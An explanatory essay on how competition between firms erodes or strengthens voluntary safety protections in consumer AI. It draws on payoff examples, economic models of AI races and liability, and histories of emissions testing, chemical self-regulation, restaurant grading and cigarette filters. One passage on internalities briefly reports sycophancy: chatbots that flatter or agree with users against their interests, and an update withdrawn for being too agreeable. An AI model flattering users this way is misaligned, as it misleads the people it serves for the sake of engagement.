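# How market competition erodes voluntary safety choices in consumer AI

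## What voluntary safety choices are and how rivals affect them

A voluntary safety choice is a protection that a firm adds to a product, or a restriction it places on itself, when no law requires it. Makers of cigarettes, cars and chatbots have all made such choices. Firms can also reverse them, and pressure from rivals sometimes leads them to do so. In other markets, the same pressure leads firms to add protections.

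Break reminders are a small example of a voluntary safety choice. On 4 August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began showing a pop-up during long sessions to ask whether this was a good time for a break. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the purpose as keeping users in control of their time. California's first law on such reminders, SB 243, did not take effect until 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* of the act, the operator of a companion chatbot must remind users to take a break at least every three hours, but only if it knows that they are minors. A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and the legal definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. A company can therefore be legally required to show the pop-up to users it knows are minors while remaining free to decide whether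 to show it to adults.

Age limits differ between firms. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18, while OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* gives 13 as the minimum age for a teenager's account. How well a limit protects minors depends on how the firm enforces it. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, noted in its review of Claude that the limit relied on users to report their own age. Anthropic has since gained a better check, because laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information on. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude uses this information to block minors.

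A firm can also hold a product back. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model named Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on the tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before release, applies that label to models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to some training after a security incident, and a longer halt to certain larger training runs. In early September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and with its strongest cyber abilities restricted to trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

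Protections like these erode when a firm removes them, weakens them or decides against adopting them. Removal is the easiest to date because the reminder stops appearing from one week to the next. A firm can also weaken a protection while nominally keeping it, for instance by moving the reminder from the second hour to the sixth, or by leaving an age limit in the terms of service but no longer acting on evidence of age. A decision not to adopt a protection is the hardest to detect. If a company never had a reminder, outsiders can't tell whether it designed one and shelved it for fear of losing users or never thought of it.

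### What decides the effect of rivalry

Buyers cannot reward a safeguard that they do not know about. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare AI systems with aviation software, which passengers have no way to inspect. Buyers could wait and count the failures after release, but by then people have already suffered them. Anyone who chats for long enough will see a break reminder, but a model tested for weeks before release may look the same on the screen as one tested hastily. The usual remedy is disclosure, in which firms, regulators or independent testers publish comparable safety information about products. Comparability matters because a buyer can do little with two companies' separate assurances that they take safety seriously.

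Buyers may also notice a protection and dislike it. Someone finishing an essay at midnight may find a reminder to take a break annoying, and a minimum age of 18 can send a 16-year-old to a competitor. Firms track these reactions through engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, which is commonly measured by daily active users or time spent. They can estimate how much a safeguard reduces engagement with an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI says that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent, though it does track whether people return each day, week or month. By that measure, a reminder that ends a session does damage only if the user then switches to another chatbot instead of returning the next day.

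In economics, an internality is a harm that buyers do to themselves and do not fully take into account when they choose. Smoking is the standard example. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, may be another. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 for being too agreeable. If people prefer the flattering version in the moment, firms competing for their attention have a reason to supply it. Better information may not help much, just as another warning does little for a smoker who already knows the risks and cannot stop.

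Other harms fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Such effects, whether harmful or beneficial, are called externalities. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Similarly, an AI model might help a criminal break into the network of a hospital that was never a customer of the model's developer. Marron's *Should We Tax Internalities Like Externalities?* groups harms to customers and harms to third parties together as harms that consumers overlook, "whether to others or themselves". In either case, customers will pay less for protection than it is worth, and a firm that responds only to its customers will supply too little of it.

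The law can make a firm bear some of the cost of the harm it causes. Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Compensation comes after the harm, but a firm that expects to pay it has a reason to prevent the harm. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of a $300 million judgment is an expected cost of $3 million. The deterrent fails when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

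A safety standard is a legally binding minimum that every seller in a market must meet, including a firm's rivals, and it applies before anyone is injured. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes California's second chatbot law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires usage reminders for children and default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. Operators may still exclude children altogether, so Anthropic's minimum age of 18 remains its own choice. OpenAI backed the bill before the governor signed it. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) wrote for the company that it supported the bill for the safety of young people, and that its version of ChatGPT for teenagers already had strong automatic protections.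 A firm that already has such protections also has a commercial reason to support a standard, because its competitors must then take on costs that it already partly bears.

Safety work takes time, and a firm loses more by delaying if the first to release a product gets a lasting gain in customers, data or revenue, known as a first-mover advantage. Early customers may find it hard to switch, and an early firm can secure scarce researchers and hardware. Askell and colleagues don't take this advantage for granted, because late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer regulations, and in some industries they have done better than the pioneers. A firm loses little by testing for another month if being first brings little benefit, but it loses more if it has a close rival. OpenAI announced its pause in August 2026 even though Anthropic had said days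 earlier that it had no need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two might end up on different release timelines while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two chatbot firms, A and B, have the same safeguard, and each must decide whether to keep it. The safeguard costs money and irritates some users, and users cannot tell what it prevents. The figures are invented and show yearly profits in millions of dollars.

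| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| **A drops it** | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A firm that drops the safeguard alone saves the cost and takes customers from the other. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and both lose something because accidents make the public warier of chatbots in general.

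If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 10 by keeping it and 12 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 6 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. A therefore earns 2 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both drop it and each earns 8, when each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers safety because its rival does or may, and all of them end at a level they would not have chosen together.

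A single owner of both products would keep the safeguard on both, since total profit is 20 with it on both, 18 with it on one and 16 with it on neither. Competition is therefore why the two firms drop it. Now suppose instead that each firm would earn 11 if neither had the safeguard. They would still drop it, and users would be no safer than in the first case, but a single owner would drop it too, because total profit would be 22 without it and 20 with it. Competition would then not be the cause.

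With the figures in the table, trusting B would not change A's choice, because A gets 2 more by dropping the safeguard whatever B does. Trust would matter if the reward for dropping it alone fell from 12 to 9. A would then do best to copy B, keeping the safeguard if B keeps it (10 against 9) and dropping it if B drops it (8 against 6). If *p* is the probability that B keeps it, A expects 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*) from keeping it and 9*p* + 8(1 − *p*) from dropping it, so keeping it is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A believable public commitment by B could be enough to raise *p* above that level.

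Competing year after year can also lead firms to keep their safeguards, even with the original figures. If A drops its safeguard and B responds by dropping its own for good, A earns 12 in the first year and 8 every year after, instead of 10 every year. A patient firm would keep its safeguard. But this works only if B notices the change, which is hard when the safeguard is something like pre-release testing.

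Liability changes these payoffs. Suppose a firm that drops the safeguard expects to pay 3 in compensation. Dropping it alone now brings 9, less than the 10 from keeping it, and dropping it alongside the rival brings 5, less than the 6 from keeping it while the rival drops. Both firms therefore keep it. Any expected cost above 2 has this effect, because 2 is what a firm gains by dropping. If the expected cost is only 1, dropping still brings more than keeping, 11 against 10 if the rival keeps the safeguard and 7 against 6 if the rival drops it, so both firms drop it and end up with 7 each. The threshold doesn't depend on how much harm the public suffers. Even if the damage were 50, a firm that expected to pay only 1 of it would still gain by dropping. A state-enforced standard removes the option of dropping and leaves both firms at 10. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early,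 and Askell and colleagues think legal pressures of this kind, together with market forces, are the most likely reason they don't race one another to the bottom.

In the original table, without liability, the figures change if buyers can see the safeguard and value it. The only firm to keep it now earns 11, and the only firm to drop it earns 7. The other figures stay the same. If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 10 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 11 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. Keeping the safeguard is better by 3 in both cases. Even if neither firm has become more conscientious, competition now protects safety because a firm that drops the safeguard loses customers to its rival.

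Real decisions are more complicated than a choice between keeping a safeguard and dropping it. Firms can keep part of a safeguard or let one decay without deciding to, and they often misjudge what their rivals are doing. Economists have built more elaborate models and tested some against real markets, but the comparison between keeping and dropping a safeguard remains central to them.

### Questions for real cases

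Nobody publishes the table for an actual market, so a claim that competition destroyed a protection has to rest on indirect evidence. It can also be hard to tell what the firm gave up. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations counts as a hazard to children and is off by default, with some exceptions, whereas O'Leary argued that memory helps ChatGPT apply its safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns. A company that cut back memory for teenagers might therefore be adding a protection or removing one.

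A decision made soon after a competitor's launch is only weak evidence that rivals caused the change. Internal messages that mention the competitor are better evidence, as are test results showing that managers knew how many users they were losing because of the safeguard. It also helps to ask what the firm would have done without rivals, for example if it had owned both products.

A firm may have removed a safeguard for reasons other than pressure from rivals. Customers may have disliked it. Competition may have been too weak, so the firm could remove the safeguard without fear of losing customers. The safeguard may have lost political support, or it may never have worked properly.

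A lawsuit, a binding standard, published ratings or a change in what customers want may stop or reverse the erosion of voluntary safety choices, and several of these may happen at once. If a firm restores a protection while pressure from its rivals is as strong as before, the date of the reversal helps to show which of these causes mattered.

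## What economic models and field studies say about competition and safety

Unlike A and B in the two-firm example, firms in economists' models can decide when to release a product, how much to spend on safety, or whether to tell customers about a flaw. The models differ on whether competition makes products safer or more dangerous, mainly because they use different assumptions about who bears the harm and what buyers notice.

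### Releasing now or waiting

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms over two periods. Each has an AI product ready but does not know whether it is safe. If a firm releases in the first period, everyone learns whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it causes harm. A firm that waits can spend the first period on beta testing (private testing before release). The test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a real danger.

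The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if the other follows. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to switching costs, to data from early users that improve the product, and to a lab's ability to speed up its own research with better models. The two products' risks are also correlated. AI companies build their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in one means the other is more likely to have a flaw.

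Some illustrative figures show how these features interact. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each period if it has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million in liability. Each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. Firms that release at the same time split the market and the resulting profit or liability. A firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market if its rival follows. Testing catches every danger. The table shows expected profit over the two periods, in millions of dollars.

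| | The products' risks are unrelated | Both products are safe or neither is |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firms wait** | 36.5 each | 24.0 each |
| **Both release early** | 34.5 each | 22.0 each |
| **One releases early** | 34.8 for it, 34.2 for the other | 24.8 for it, 19.2 for the other |

In both columns, the firms earn the most in total when both wait. Early release loses $4 million on average in the first period (48 minus 52), and with a perfect test the firms learn nothing from it that they could not have learned in private. But when both products are safe or neither is, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. It earns 24.8 rather than 24.0 if the rival waits, and 22.0 rather than 19.2 if the rival releases early. Both therefore release early and earn 22.0 each, less than the 24.0 each would have earned if both had waited. Competition causes this race to the bottom,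 since a single owner of both products would have waited.

When the two products' risks are unrelated, a firm does better to wait if its rival waits and to release if its rival releases. Both may wait, or both may release because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. A firm also loses less early on if its rival releases too, because the two share the loss. The race is harder to avoid when the risks are correlated, because a head start is worth most if the rival later releases a safe product, and that is more likely when the two products tend to be safe together.

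With weaker testing, the same model can produce too little early entry. If the chance of danger rises to 60%, the test catches only three-quarters of unsafe products, and the two risks remain perfectly correlated, a firm that releases alone expects $4 million over the two periods. Its rival expects $16 million because it waits and enters only if the first firm's product proves safe. If both wait, each expects about $7 million. Neither wants to go first, although a release by one of them would bring the pair $20 million instead of $14 million.

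"Too little" here means too little to maximize the firms' combined profit. In this model, an early release is an experiment on the public. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large enough and the two periods count equally, the best outcome is for neither firm to release early. Reluctance to go first may then protect people, even if it lowers profits.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a firm should face. For a single firm without rivals, its interest matches society's when

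external harm ÷ private liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit.

External harm is the part of the total harm that the firm doesn't pay for, and consumer surplus is the benefit buyers get beyond the price. In an example where profit is 10, consumer surplus is 20 and total harm is 90, consumer surplus is twice the profit, so external harm must be twice the firm's liability. The liability is therefore 30 and the external harm is 60. The firm then receives a third of the total benefit (10 of 30) and pays for a third of the total harm (30 of 90).

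In a single period, both the firm and society would accept a risk of up to 25%. If the liability were only 10, the firm would release a product with a 40% chance of being unsafe. With liability at the full 90, it would hold back a product with a 15% chance, even though people would gain from it on average. The condition therefore doesn't require a firm to pay for all the harm it causes, because the firm doesn't receive all the benefit it creates.

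With two firms, setting liability at this level makes their joint interest match society's, but each can still gain by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening the first-mover advantage, such as through public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They also want more diverse research, so that products do not all share the same flaws. (Open weights could reduce that diversity if many firms built on the same model.) Where these measures fall short, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules on risky releases.

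The model lets a firm test and wait but not spend money to make its product safer, which is an important omission for studying voluntary safety choices. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is more plausible for a chatbot on a company's own servers than for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Spending on safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable view of competition. Tsoy considers a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing businesses build products on it. For example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does so loses reputation or is fined. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such mistakes with extra safety training.

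The provider decides how much to invest, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then choose how much to spend on safety, and after that how much to sell. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, but part of that gain comes at its competitors' expense.

In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formulas, five businesses sell products with a substitutability of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If one business becomes slightly safer and the five together gain $1 as a result, that business gains about $2.33 and its four rivals together lose about $1.33. The business therefore spends more on safety than it would if the five maximised their joint profit.

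A business that overinvests in this sense may still be investing too little for the public. In the example, the total benefit is $2.50 once buyers' gains from lower prices are included, so the business still has slightly too little reason to invest, though with eight businesses it would have slightly too much. Neither calculation includes injuries to consumers that the businesses don't pay for, and including them would in most cases justify more safety spending.

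More competition can also reduce spending on safety training, because each additional rival leaves a business with fewer sales that benefit from it. Going from two businesses to five, with products that are equally substitutable, cuts the value each places on a given reduction in accident costs by about a third. Whether competition raises safety therefore depends on the comparison. Five rivals may each spend more than they would agree on together, but less than they would with only one rival.

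In Tsoy's model, the provider's safety work benefits every business that uses its AI model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees, which it negotiates after it has spent the money. It may therefore invest too little in safety, even when the businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more. Shifting existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety spending if that spending can prevent most accidents. A binding minimum standard never lowers safety spending, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market or deter businesses from using AI.

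Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents hurt the business responsible for them. The optimistic result depends mostly on the second assumption. If customers cannot tell which product harmed them, or if the people harmed are not customers, a business gains little from being safer than its rivals. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to other businesses and also sell directly to the public, so they occupy both positions.

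### Committing to go slower

The race models cover harm large enough to hurt every firm, including those that did not cause it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays its arrival at AGI.

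If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. The reason, Dziuda told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving each firm more computing power or money can lower the risk when the number of firms is below that cutoff, because some of it goes to safety, but raises the risk when the number is above it.

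A firm can sometimes benefit from a credible commitment to go slower. If rivals believe the firm can't quietly break its promise, they have less need to hurry and may move some of their own resources into safety. The firm accepts a smaller chance of winning to reduce the chance of a disaster that would ruin it too. It benefits only if rivals respond by slowing down and the fall in shared risk is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also see this as a commercial reason for AI companies to ask for regulation, since a common rule relieves the pressure on all of them at once.

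*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Racing, they take 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These figures assume that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and Gan presents them as illustrations, not estimates. The number of months matters less than the model's result that one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would.

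Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint depends on the size of the danger. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own rate. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm does better to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. As in the two-firm example, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide what it has built until release can gain a larger lead before the other reacts.

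The shared danger in these models is weak or absent for most consumer protections. A company that drops its break reminders does not put its competitors out of business. A scandal may make the public warier of all chatbots, as in the two-firm example, but the offender's rivals may also gain its customers. One company's promise to keep its break reminders therefore gives the others less reason to follow than a promise to delay a dangerous model would.

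### Hidden flaws and addictive design

In all the models so far, firms know about the danger and customers play a small part. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask why firms don't win customers by exposing their competitors' hidden fees, such as the price of printer ink or a hotel's charges for extras.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Half the guests are unwary and spend $40 on overpriced extras that cost the hotel almost nothing, which brings in $20 per guest on average. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. Now an honest hotel opens, charges $100 with extras included, and advertises that other hotels overcharge for them. A guest who sees the advertisement can pay $100 there, or take the $80 room elsewhere and avoid the extras at a cost of perhaps $10 in inconvenience. The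 second option is $10 cheaper, so the honest hotel's advertising sends informed guests to its competitors.

Exposing the trick is profitable only if few guests are unwary. If a fifth were unwary, the extras would bring in $8 per guest, the room would cost $92 and an informed guest would pay $102 in all, so the honest hotel would win that guest's business. With these figures, competition brings the hidden cost into the open when fewer than a quarter of guests are unwary.

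The argument about overpriced minibars applies to a safety flaw only if careless customers subsidise careful ones and the careful ones can easily avoid the flaw. Those conditions might hold for a free or cheap chatbot whose heaviest users keep it profitable while others use it for ten minutes a day. They don't hold for a brake fault, which even a well-informed driver can't avoid by driving carefully. When customers can't avoid a fault themselves, a safer manufacturer has more reason to advertise its safety, provided that buyers believe the claim.

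A firm that competes for attention may profit from a product that people use more and enjoy less. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models online platforms that choose how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service is worse to join overall, but once people are on it, each further minute is harder to give up. When people have little attention to spare, a single platform already gets most of it and gains little from making its service more addictive. Two platforms must take minutes from each other, so each adds addictive features, and users may end up worse off than under a monopoly.

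Ichihashi and Kim find that limits on use can make platforms less addictive and users better off, because a platform gains less from capturing extra minutes. The default time limits for children in California's second chatbot law could have that effect, although parents can change them. Charging for the service can also help, since people pay more for a service they are glad to have joined. The conclusion depends on attention being scarce and on platforms being able to sacrifice quality to get more of users' time. Experiments with social media users and with flattering chatbots test these assumptions more directly than a model can.

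### Evidence from garages, chemical plants and restaurants

The economic models of AI competition are too new to have much of a track record, but older industries offer evidence on some of their parts. Vehicle inspections come closest to a direct test of how competitors affect a business's behaviour. In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions test that every car must pass. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a bad car mostly harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, comparing garages with more and fewer competitors nearby.

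Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which explains why they might be lenient. Customer preference alone does not explain the difference, because drivers everywhere want their cars to pass, but drivers with more garages nearby could more easily go elsewhere. State limits on prices probably strengthened the effect by leading garages to compete through leniency when they could not charge less.

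The study did not assign competitors to garages at random, so neighbourhoods with many garages may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure. The leniency was also illegal, so these garages were breaking a binding standard rather than dropping a protection they had chosen to offer. If anything, that makes the result more worrying for voluntary choices, because competition weakened even a safeguard required by law. It also shows that a standard does little when the firms that apply it depend on customers whose cars they are supposed to fail.

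The chemical industry tried to solve the problem by agreement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. The programme had no explicit penalties for members who fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

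Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for. But joining was voluntary and heavier polluters were more likely to join, which may explain part of the gap. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

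The same two researchers estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership did reduce accidents, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 70%. One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from emissions. If so, a voluntary code worked only where firms already bore a good part of the harm. Neither study measured how strongly the companies competed, so they are better evidence about unenforced promises than about competition.

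Restaurant hygiene is a more favourable case because the customer is the person at risk. In 1998 Los Angeles County began inspecting restaurants and issuing them A, B or C grade cards to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used differences in when cities within the county made the cards compulsory. Inspection scores rose, and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. For years this was a leading example of disclosure making businesses compete on safety.

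The health result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested it with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so the later fall in illness looked like an effect of the cards in the original comparison. They found the same apparent benefit when they ran the test on other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

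Of the remaining evidence, the higher inspection scores only weakly suggest cleaner kitchens, since an inspector may hesitate to deny a restaurant an A over a single point. The shift in revenue is more persuasive evidence for a narrower claim, that customers use a simple, comparable grade when they see one. It is still unproven whether restaurants cleaned enough to prevent hospitalizations.

Even a reliable grade works only if customers want what it measures. Diners want clean food, so publishing hygiene scores gives a dirty restaurant a reason to improve. But New York drivers whose cars were likely to fail could have used published pass rates to find a lenient garage.

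## Cigarette filters and tar claims

Smokers in the early 1950s had more reason than most customers to want a published safety rating. Two studies in 1950 had linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and a laboratory soon showed that tar, the sticky residue of tobacco smoke, could cause skin cancer in mice. No American law required companies to respond, so adding filters that trapped some of the tar was a voluntary safety choice. Filtered cigarettes rose from 1% or 2% of cigarette sales in 1950 to more than 10% by the end of 1954.

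Six companies dominated the market, and the smaller ones competed hardest on health. P. Lorillard, with 6% of sales, launched Kent in 1952 with a filter called Micronite and advertised "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Philip Morris offered to take the fear out of smoking. Such advertising reminded customers that cigarettes might kill them. *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) argues that companies used it anyway because all of them shared the damage, while the advertiser gained the customers who switched brands. John Calfee was then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising.

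Suppose an advertising campaign frightens smokers and shrinks every company's sales by 5%. A company with 6% of the market loses sales equal to 0.3% of the original market, and comes out ahead if it takes more than that from its rivals. A company with 30% loses 1.5% and has fewer customers to win from rivals. The four smaller cigarette companies used fear this way, but the two largest, R.J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, never did. Cigarette sales per person, which had grown almost without a break since 1931, fell by about 3% in 1953 and 6% in 1954.

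### How Kent's filter got weaker

The first Kent filter cigarettes contained less tar than the five leading brands. When Consumer Reports tested cigarettes in February 1953, Kent scored 7 for tar and those brands scored between 11 and 16. Most other filter brands were no improvement, since they were usually longer than ordinary cigarettes and gave off about 20% more nicotine.

Information about tar then became scarce. The FTC circulated draft advertising guides in late 1954 and formally issued them in 1955. They banned references to lungs, throats and doctors, and allowed tar claims only with scientific proof that the claim was true and the difference significant. Companies could still advertise a cigarette's filter and taste, but not how much the filter removed. Calfee found no published tar ratings between February 1953 and March 1957.

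A strong filter now removed some of Kent's flavour and gave it no advantage that a smoker could check. Lorillard began advertising Kent's taste instead and loosened the filter. Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, later reported that by 1955 Kent's tar had risen sixfold and its nicotine fourfold. By 1957 Lorillard had replaced the original filter with the common, less effective type, and tar and nicotine had risen again.

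The sixfold figure probably starts from an earlier, lower reading than the one published in 1953, because six times the 1953 reading would have put Kent far above every other brand. Comparing Kent with Lucky Strike, an unfiltered cigarette, within each test avoids the problem of changing scales. Kent had 56% less tar than Lucky Strike in the 1953 test. In tests that Reader's Digest published in July 1957, regular Kent had 19% less and king-size Kent only 3% less.

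Filter brands grew to about 35% of the market by 1957. Smokers were paying for the appearance of protection, and the erosion of safety was hard to see because the cigarettes still had filters.

Competition probably contributed, since a smoker who found Kent too weak could switch to a stronger-tasting filter brand such as Winston. But a company that owned every brand would also have had little reason to keep a filter that dulled the taste and whose benefit nobody could measure. The lack of published figures mattered more than the number of competitors. The first Micronite filter also contained asbestos, so removing it made Kent safer in that respect.

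### The tar derby

New ratings in Consumer Reports in March 1957 and Reader's Digest in July and August showed that some filter cigarettes produced more tar than the same company's unfiltered ones. In the Digest's tests, Reynolds' filtered Winston produced 32.6 milligrams of tar and its unfiltered Camel 31.0. At congressional hearings that summer, the cancer researcher Ernst Wynder testified that companies could cut tar by 40% and that doing so would probably reduce the risk of cancer.

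Lorillard put a better filter on Kent within weeks, and its advertisements included bar graphs of tar levels. Other companies followed, and the contest became known as the tar derby. Even some unfiltered cigarettes improved, although the FTC had found in 1951 that this was technically impossible. The table gives the Digest's tar figures in milligrams per cigarette.

| Cigarette | July 1957 | Later test |
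|---|---|---|
| Kent, king size (filter) | 30.4 | 23.4 (August 1957) |
| Kent, regular (filter) | 25.6 | 19.7 (August 1957) |
| Old Gold, regular (no filter) | 30.9 | 22.4 (July 1958) |
| Lucky Strike (no filter) | 31.5 | 28.6 (July 1958) |
| Camel (no filter) | 31.0 | 28.7 (July 1958) |

Lorillard, which made Kent and Old Gold, made much deeper cuts than the two market leaders, which made Lucky Strike and Camel. Across the market, the sales-weighted average nicotine per cigarette fell from 3.01 milligrams in 1955 to 1.82 in 1959, a drop of about 40%. Researchers at the time assumed that tar fell by a similar proportion, but unpublished data from Philip Morris suggest that it fell by only about 25% between 1954 and 1960.

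The FTC ended the contest. In December 1959 it told the companies that it would treat any claim of low tar as a claim of better health and require scientific evidence of the benefit. Lung cancer takes so long to develop that nobody could have produced such evidence for years. In February 1960 the FTC announced that all six companies had agreed to drop tar and nicotine claims from their advertising.

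Its position had some basis, because the Surgeon General had recently written that no filter had been shown to materially reduce the risk of lung cancer. The agreement also suited the largest companies, which had never advertised tar levels. Brown & Williamson, a smaller firm that depended on filter brands, resisted before giving in. An industry spokesman told the New York Times that the change would be "a lot easier on the cigaret business".

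Kent's advertisements again appealed to smokers' appetite for "a real good smoke", and Lorillard brought back an unfiltered king-size Old Gold. In August 1963, Reader's Digest wrote that "nothing" had happened to filter cigarettes since 1961.

Under pressure from the American Cancer Society and others, the FTC let companies advertise tar figures again in 1966. It said that a tar figure alone was not a health claim, although health was the only reason smokers had to care about it. The industry's own advertising code still banned such figures, and the code's administrator persuaded eight manufacturers to keep following it. Lorillard, which was about to launch a low-tar brand called True, left the code at once, and American Tobacco soon did the same. In 1967 the FTC began testing cigarettes on its own smoking machines, and in 1970 the major companies pledged to print its ratings in all their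 advertisements.

### Calfee's case for competition

According to Calfee, competing cigarette companies publicised the danger of smoking before any federal report on smoking and health, although this hurt the whole industry. They also cut tar fastest in the three years when the FTC neither helped nor stopped them. He thought this record showed nearly the opposite of what economists had often assumed, which was that no cigarette seller would tell the truth about the danger unless the government forced it to.

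*The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) repeated the argument more bluntly. It estimated that about half of all the improvement in cigarettes since 1957 had come in less than two years of the tar derby. The companies had relied on figures from independent laboratories, and apparently none had designed a test to favor its own brand. The paper argued that the FTC, by demanding proof that would take decades to gather, had protected smokers from a possibly exaggerated claim but exposed them to more tar.

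The Surgeon General's 1964 report had far more scientific support than the studies of the early 1950s, yet sales per person fell by only 3.5% that year and rose again in 1965. Calfee blamed this weak response on the advertising rules, which stopped companies from using the report against one another. Stock prices fit this account. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* examined the share prices of the major cigarette companies from 1950 to 1965 and found that the fear advertising of 1953–54 reduced their value, while the 1964 report had no significant effect.

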